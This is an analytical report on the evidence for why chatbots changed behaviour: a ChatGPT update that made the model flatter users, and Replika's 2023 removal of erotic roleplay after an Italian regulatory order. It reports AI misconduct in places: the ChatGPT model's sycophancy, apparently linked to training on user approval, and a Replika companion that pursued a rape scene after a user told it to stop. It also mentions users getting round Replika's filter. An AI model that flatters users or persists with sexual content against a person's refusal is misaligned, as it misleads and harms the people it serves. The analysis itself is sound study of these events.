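There is strong evidence that the new weights caused the increase in flattery. Complaints surged within days of the release, some testers had noticed something odd beforehand, and OpenAI, which could compare the two models directly, restored the old one. The main weakness is that nearly all the decisive evidence comes from OpenAI and includes no measurements that anyone else could check. There is only moderate support for the explanation that training the model on users' approval caused the problem. Such a reward could plausibly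 produce flattery, but OpenAI changed several parts of the training together and has not shown what each contributed.

The evidence that the system prompt caused the sycophancy is weak. The line that observers blamed apparently predated the problem, and the leaked comparison covered the wrong dates. OpenAI may still have changed the prompt on launch day without disclosing it, or the old line may have affected the new model differently. The prompt probably contributed more to the recovery than to the problem, since OpenAI rewrote it specifically to reduce the flattery before the old model returned.

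Stored memory is very unlikely to have been the main cause, given when the complaints began and that OpenAI later expanded the feature. It may well have made the flattery worse for some people, as the company reported. It is not known how many people this affected, how strongly, or how much of the effect came from the update's changes to what ChatGPT saved.

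## Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023

Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets users set up a companion as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner. Until February 2023, the companion would also take part in erotic roleplay, writing sexual scenes with the user. Companions began to refuse that month, within days of an order from Italy's data protection authority. Many users said their companions had also become cold or forgetful, or seemed like someone else.

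### From the Italian order to the fine

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | The Italian authority restricts Replika's use of data about people in Italy |
| First days of February | Users in many countries report that their companions refuse erotic roleplay |
| February | Chief executive Eugenia Kuyda mentions new "safety measures and filters" on Reddit |
| 20 March | Reuters publishes her explanation |
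| 24 March | Luka offers the earlier version to people who joined before 1 February |
| 22 June | The Italian authority suspends its restriction, on conditions |
| 10 April 2025 | The authority finds that Luka broke data protection law; the fine is 5 million euros |

The case began on 2 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an urgent order that applied only to users in Italy (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*). The Garante objected that Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age. It also found that the chatbot gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable people, and that the privacy policy left out essential information. The order did not require Luka, Replika's developer, to remove erotic roleplay.

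The restriction took effect as soon as Luka received the order, and Luka complied by blocking Replika in Italy altogether. Press reports described a 20-day deadline to comply, but the 20 days were for telling the Garante what Luka had done.

Elsewhere the app kept running, but it behaved differently. Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023) describes companions that changed the subject or dodged flirtatious questions. An administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users announced that erotic roleplay was "dead" and claimed the company had told them so. Luka did not explain the change, and Kuyda's Reddit post about filters gave no details. "We are all speculating in the dark," one user wrote in an open letter to Luka. Moderators of the Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines.

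In March, Kuyda said clearly in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) that Replika no longer allowed adult content. Four days after the report appeared, she announced on Facebook that existing customers could switch back, but people who had joined after 1 February could not. She said Luka would build a separate app for romantic relationships.

The fine came two years later, in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), which concerns Luka's practices as of 2 February 2023. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its various uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and lacked proper age checks. The Garante's press release *AI* gives the amount as 5 million euros and mentions a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka has challenged the decision in court. None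 of these findings concerns the change in the companions' behaviour, so the fine is not evidence of what caused it.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, suspended its restriction on Replika in June 2023 on condition that Luka introduce measures such as age checks. In its 2025 decision, it ordered Luka to improve those checks within 30 days. This is hard to reconcile with Boles's statement that Replika remains banned in Italy.

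### The evidence for a product decision

The refusals had most of the signs of a policy. They began abruptly, concerned one subject and used set phrases. Vice quotes "let's change the subject", and Tong, a month later, quotes "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka may have rewritten the line in between or used several from the start.

According to The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion*, users in all countries began to report the loss of erotic roleplay within days of the Italian ruling. This rules out a restriction limited to Italy, but not a new model, which would also have reached everyone.

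The loss of pictures is better evidence of a policy change. Paying users had been able to get "spicy selfies" of their companions, which Luka had advertised heavily, but Vice found in its own tests that Replika no longer sent them. A new language model or a loss of memory would be unlikely to stop the pictures in the same month as the erotic text, but a decision to stop offering sexual content would explain both.

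Kuyda's statements resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that she confirmed the new filters and cited ethical and safety concerns. She told Tong that the aim was to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", meaning romance suitable for most teenagers.

The refusals were not entirely consistent. One Tuesday in February, users reported that some roleplay had come back. Vice's reporter got mostly deflections that day, but the next day the chatbot suggested a make-out session. Luka may have adjusted the filter overnight, but a few conversations each day are too few to rule out chance.

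### Whether the order was the reason

Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with pressure from investors. According to The Decoder, she also said that work on the filters had begun long before the ruling. Around 2018, Luka began considering limits on romantic conversations, but users persuaded it that these conversations helped with loneliness.

The timing makes people doubt her. If Luka had released the filters at a random time in a six-month period, the chance of their arriving in the week after the order would be about 1 in 26. But bad publicity could have prompted both the Garante and Luka to act at about the same time. The Garante based its order partly on recent press reports about Replika's effect on children and vulnerable people. In January, Vice had reported that companions were making unwanted sexual advances, and one man said that his tried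 to act out a rape scene after he had told it to stop.

Luka also had a commercial reason to remove erotic roleplay. Many leading venture capital firms avoid investing in pornography, and Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after it removed pornographic content from its app. Kuyda denied that investors had influenced her, and two members of Replika's board did not answer Tong's questions.

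A letter that Luka sent to the Garante on 31 March 2023 fits poorly with Kuyda's denial. In it, the company asked the authority to lift the restriction and listed the measures it had taken "with specific reference" to the order, in the words of the Garante's summary. One was limiting sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. Eleven days before the letter, Reuters had published the claim that the limit on sexual content was unrelated to the order.

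The letter does not prove that Kuyda was wrong about February. It describes what Luka had in place by the end of March, after it had restored roleplay for existing users. A company that wants a regulator to lift an order also has reason to mention any measure that might help, even one it introduced for another purpose. Luka could have been preparing the filters for months and released them sooner because of the order, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

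Luka's internal records could rule out the order as the trigger if they show that the filters went live before the company received it. The cut-off of 1 February, one day before the date of the order, would fit such a release, but Luka could equally have chosen that date afterwards for convenience. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that Luka removed the feature in response to the order. They cite Tong's reporting for the removal but do not mention Kuyda's denial in that passage.

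### Could a filter change a whole personality?

Users complained about much more than the chatbot refusing erotic roleplay. Andrew McCarroll told Tong that it felt as if Luka had "lobotomized" his companion and that the person he knew was gone. *replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023) reproduces a tweet of 14 February in which someone argued that the loss of sexting was a side issue. The "real problem", they wrote, was that the new filters were so strict that they had turned Replika into Cleverbot, an older chatbot known for disconnected replies.

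A strict filter could produce this impression. According to The Decoder, Reddit users reported that the filter sometimes reacted to non-erotic messages about the relationship. If it blocked 5% of a companion's harmless affectionate replies, and the companion generated 40 such replies each evening, the user would see at least one rejection on 87% of evenings (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

A wrongly blocked reply would also affect the replies that followed. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that the model bases each reply on the latest messages in the conversation. A model that has just written "let's change the subject" will probably continue in a cooler tone. If one reply in 20 were wrongly blocked, and the latest messages included the companion's last five replies, about 23% of replies (1 − 0.95⁵) would have a deflection among those five and could be affected by it.

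Luka's letter also describes some filters that look for keywords, phrases and patterns linked to harm, such as self-harm or insults, and then prompt the model to respond suitably, for example by changing the topic. If the filters for sexual content worked the same way, the model would have written many of the deflections itself, in varying words, which would explain why some companions became evasive without using a stock phrase.

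According to De Freitas and colleagues, free users also reported that their chatbots' personalities had changed, although Luka sold erotic roleplay only to subscribers. A filter applied to everyone could explain these reports without a new model, because Vice had found in January that sexual conversations were common in the free version too.

However, a filter should leave conversations about recipes or work almost unchanged. A user who had saved such a conversation in January could have sent the same messages in February, in a new conversation without any romance, and compared the replies. Clearly duller replies would have pointed to a change in the model or its general instructions. Neither Vice nor Tong mentions anyone who made this comparison, and users who complained that the personality was "gone" rarely said what the conversation was about.

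### Whether Luka changed the model

Luka changed Replika's language model at some point. Replika once used a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. According to a note The Decoder added to its article, Replika had moved to a GPT-2 model with up to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 is older and much smaller than GPT-3, so the move could have made companions less coherent on every subject. Luka said it wanted to add features faster and control the model better. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's restrictions on sexual content may have been another reason.

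The note gives no date for the move. It could explain the wider loss of personality if it happened in February 2023, but not if it happened a year or more earlier. Users were also sharing rumours of a coming update with a much more capable model, but Vice could not confirm them.

Some of the new restraint may also have come from a less visible change in the model's weights. Luka told the Garante that it refined its model with users' reactions, such as "love" or "offensive", and short extracts from the conversations for context, after removing names and other identifying details. These reactions therefore shaped the model that all users shared, not one user's companion. Luka also said that it had trained its models to avoid inappropriate content, but the Garante's summary doesn't say when.

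De Freitas and colleagues found that some Reddit posts that software had classified as joyful were about ways round the filter. This favours a separate filter over retraining. A user can sometimes get past a filter for particular words by choosing others, whereas a model trained to avoid a subject tends to recognise it however it is worded. The evidence is modest, since users also find ways round a model's training.

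Travis Butterworth, who had "married" his companion Lily Rose in the app, saw glimpses of the chatbot's earlier behaviour before it turned cold again. He attributed this to changes in the code, and De Freitas and colleagues note that Luka may have adjusted the filters several times after the first update. But a single unchanged filter could produce the same pattern if it reacted to some evenings' conversations and not others.

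### Whether stored facts survived

Vice reported that some companions seemed not to remember who their users were. If Luka had deleted what it stored about those users, the loss of memory would be a separate cause of the change in behaviour.

A filter can make a companion seem forgetful without deleting anything. If the companion refuses to act as a user's wife, for example, it may seem to have forgotten their marriage. The user could have checked this by asking for a neutral fact, such as his dog's name. A correct answer would have shown that the stored facts had survived and that something else was causing the refusal. The published accounts do not include such a check, so there is no direct evidence either way.

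The indirect evidence counts against memory loss as the cause. Luka told the Garante that it keeps profile details, conversation topics and preferences long enough for the chatbot to recall them. New users could not get erotic roleplay either, though their companions had no memories to lose. When Butterworth switched back to the earlier version, Lily Rose was sexual again at once, without his having to teach her anything.

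That last point is weaker than it looks, because Butterworth described her enthusiasm to Tong, not what she knew about their three years together. Kuyda had also promised to return companions "exactly the way they were", and Luka could have kept that promise by loading a copy of the old memories along with the old version.

### What the switch back could have shown

The March offer allowed the closest thing to a proper test in this case. A user with an eligible account could switch between two versions of the same companion, so she could have sent both the same 20 messages in one evening. If both versions had the same stored notes, any clear difference in their replies would have come from the model, the filters or the instructions.

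Luka's rule about sign-up dates allowed a larger comparison. Someone who joined in the last week of January could switch back and someone who joined a week later could not, though both had used Replika for almost the same time. Statisticians call a comparison of people just on either side of a cutoff a regression discontinuity. Nobody could have joined early to qualify, because Kuyda announced the cutoff seven weeks after it had passed.

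Comparing only the people who switched back with everyone else would be misleading. Those who switched were probably the ones who had missed the old version most, and they may have talked to their companions more affectionately. The solution is to compare everyone who could switch with everyone who could not, and then to divide by the share who did:

effect of the old version = (Y₁ − Y₀) / s

Y₁ is the rate of warm replies among people who joined just before the cutoff date, Y₀ is the rate among those who joined just after it, and s is the share of the first group who switched back to the old version. Suppose volunteers from both groups send the same affectionate messages, and 62% of the replies are warm in the first group and 32% in the second. If 60% of the first group switched back, the old version made warm replies 50 percentage points more common for those who used it ((Y₁ − Y₀) / s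 = (62 − 32) / 0.6 = 50).

The two groups may have differed in other ways. People who joined in February may have read about the Italian order, and those who wanted a sexual companion had less reason to join. A companion created in January might also hold notes from a few days of erotic roleplay, while one created in February would not. The cutoff is also somewhat uncertain, because Kuyda offered the switch to customers who had signed up before 1 February, while Luka's letter refers to users who were active on that date. Someone who had joined in 2021 but stopped using the app by Christmas would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second.

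Even a perfect comparison would have left the main question open, because it would measure the effect of everything that Luka restored together. In the notation used earlier, with W for the weights, P for the instructions and filters and M for stored memory, a switch that only relaxed the filters would have given users

B(W₁, P₀, M₁)

A switch that also brought back an earlier model would have given them

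B(W₀, P₀, M₁)

Kuyda's post and Tong's report fit either possibility. If Luka had told users which was true, Butterworth's experience would have been much more informative. If the old personality had returned while the new weights were still in place, that would have shown that the filters alone had been suppressing it.

The comparison would also have become harder to interpret over time. Butterworth worried that the developers would forget Lily Rose and leave her an "obsolete model". If Luka kept improving only the newer version, then within a few months the two versions would differ by more than the February changes.

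### What research on users adds

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, and divided them at 3 February. Posts rose from about 93 a day to 374. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141 and remained unusually common for nearly a month. The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

The researchers also checked whether something else could explain the rise by comparing it with two other periods. The share of negative posts had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023. The rise in February 2023 was 12 percentage points greater than the change in the first period and 15 points greater than the change in the second. Something specific to February 2023, rather than updates in general, had clearly upset users.

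But the Italian order also became public on 3 February, so some of the posts may have come from people whose own companions had not changed, but who were reacting to the news or to other users' posts. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, and found that 60 expressed sadness about changes in the user's Replika and 40 about its complete loss. The posts are good evidence of when and how badly people became upset, but weaker evidence of how many companions had changed.

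A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues, published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2026, compares this event with the replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports that the researchers analysed 54,861 posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The daily averages in the 2024 preprint imply that about 25% of Replika posts were negative before the update, nearly twice the 13% in the later paper. The researchers may have selected or classified posts differently for the two papers, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

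Users' distress cannot show which component of a chatbot changed. OpenAI replaced a model, while Luka said it had added filters, yet users of both ChatGPT and Replika wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika also mentioned mental health, compared with 15% of those about ChatGPT. Replika's users reacted more strongly, but their relationships were more often romantic, and Luka, unlike OpenAI, had not announced its change in advance.

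A user's report that "her personality is gone" does little to show whether the cause was a new model or an overactive filter. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose 40% of users would say this after a change of model and 35% after an overactive filter. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should then put the chance of a new model at 53% (0.40 / 0.75). An identical refusal in every conversation is far more informative. If 90% of users would see one under a filter and 5% under a new model, the chance of a filter rises from 50% to about 95%. A screenshot of the exact wording is therefore more useful to an investigator than a description of how the companion seems.

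The preprint's experiments give further reasons for caution. In one, 302 users of companion apps imagined an update and rated how far their companion had lost its identity, on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 46 among those who imagined that the companion only got better at understanding language, compared with 18 among those who imagined no change. Even imagining a harmless improvement can therefore make users feel that their companion has lost some of its identity.

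In another experiment, with 320 users, some imagined that their companion had turned cold. Their average rating for mourning was 51, but it fell to 39 when the company also let them go back to the original, which supports Luka's decision to offer the switch. But among people told that nothing had changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that it made them wonder whether the update had altered something. Luka's offer could have had this effect on real users, so complaints from after 24 March are weaker evidence of a change than those from early February.

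In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of companion users and found that how people make sense of an ending depends on how human they consider the companion, whom they hold responsible and how final the loss seems. Butterworth told Tong that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self" and that "she knows it". A user who believes his companion knows she has changed may take what she writes about the change as a first-hand account, although the model has no record of how an earlier version behaved.

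### The verdict on each cause

A product policy caused the refusals of erotic roleplay. The evidence is very strong, because Kuyda confirmed both the decision and the filters, and the stock phrases and missing pictures fit her account. It is unproven whether the Italian order prompted the decision. The order probably affected at least the timing, because the two events were so close together and because of how Luka later described its limits on sexual content to the Garante, but it did not require the company to change Replika for users outside Italy.

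It is unclear whether a new model contributed to the wider loss of personality. Luka moved from GPT-3 to GPT-2 on a date it has not made public, and it trained its models to avoid inappropriate content. Either step could have played a part. However, filters that also blocked ordinary affection could have caused most of the loss without any change to the model's weights. They are the simpler explanation because Luka is known to have introduced them in February 2023. If any users saved their chats, comparing replies on neutral subjects from the same account in January and February might still show which explanation is right.

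Memory loss was probably not a main cause. It cannot explain why new users got the same refusals, and Butterworth's companion behaved as she had before as soon as he switched versions. Some users may still have lost stored facts that month through a fault or a change in the memory system, but nobody has properly checked the reports of forgetful companions.
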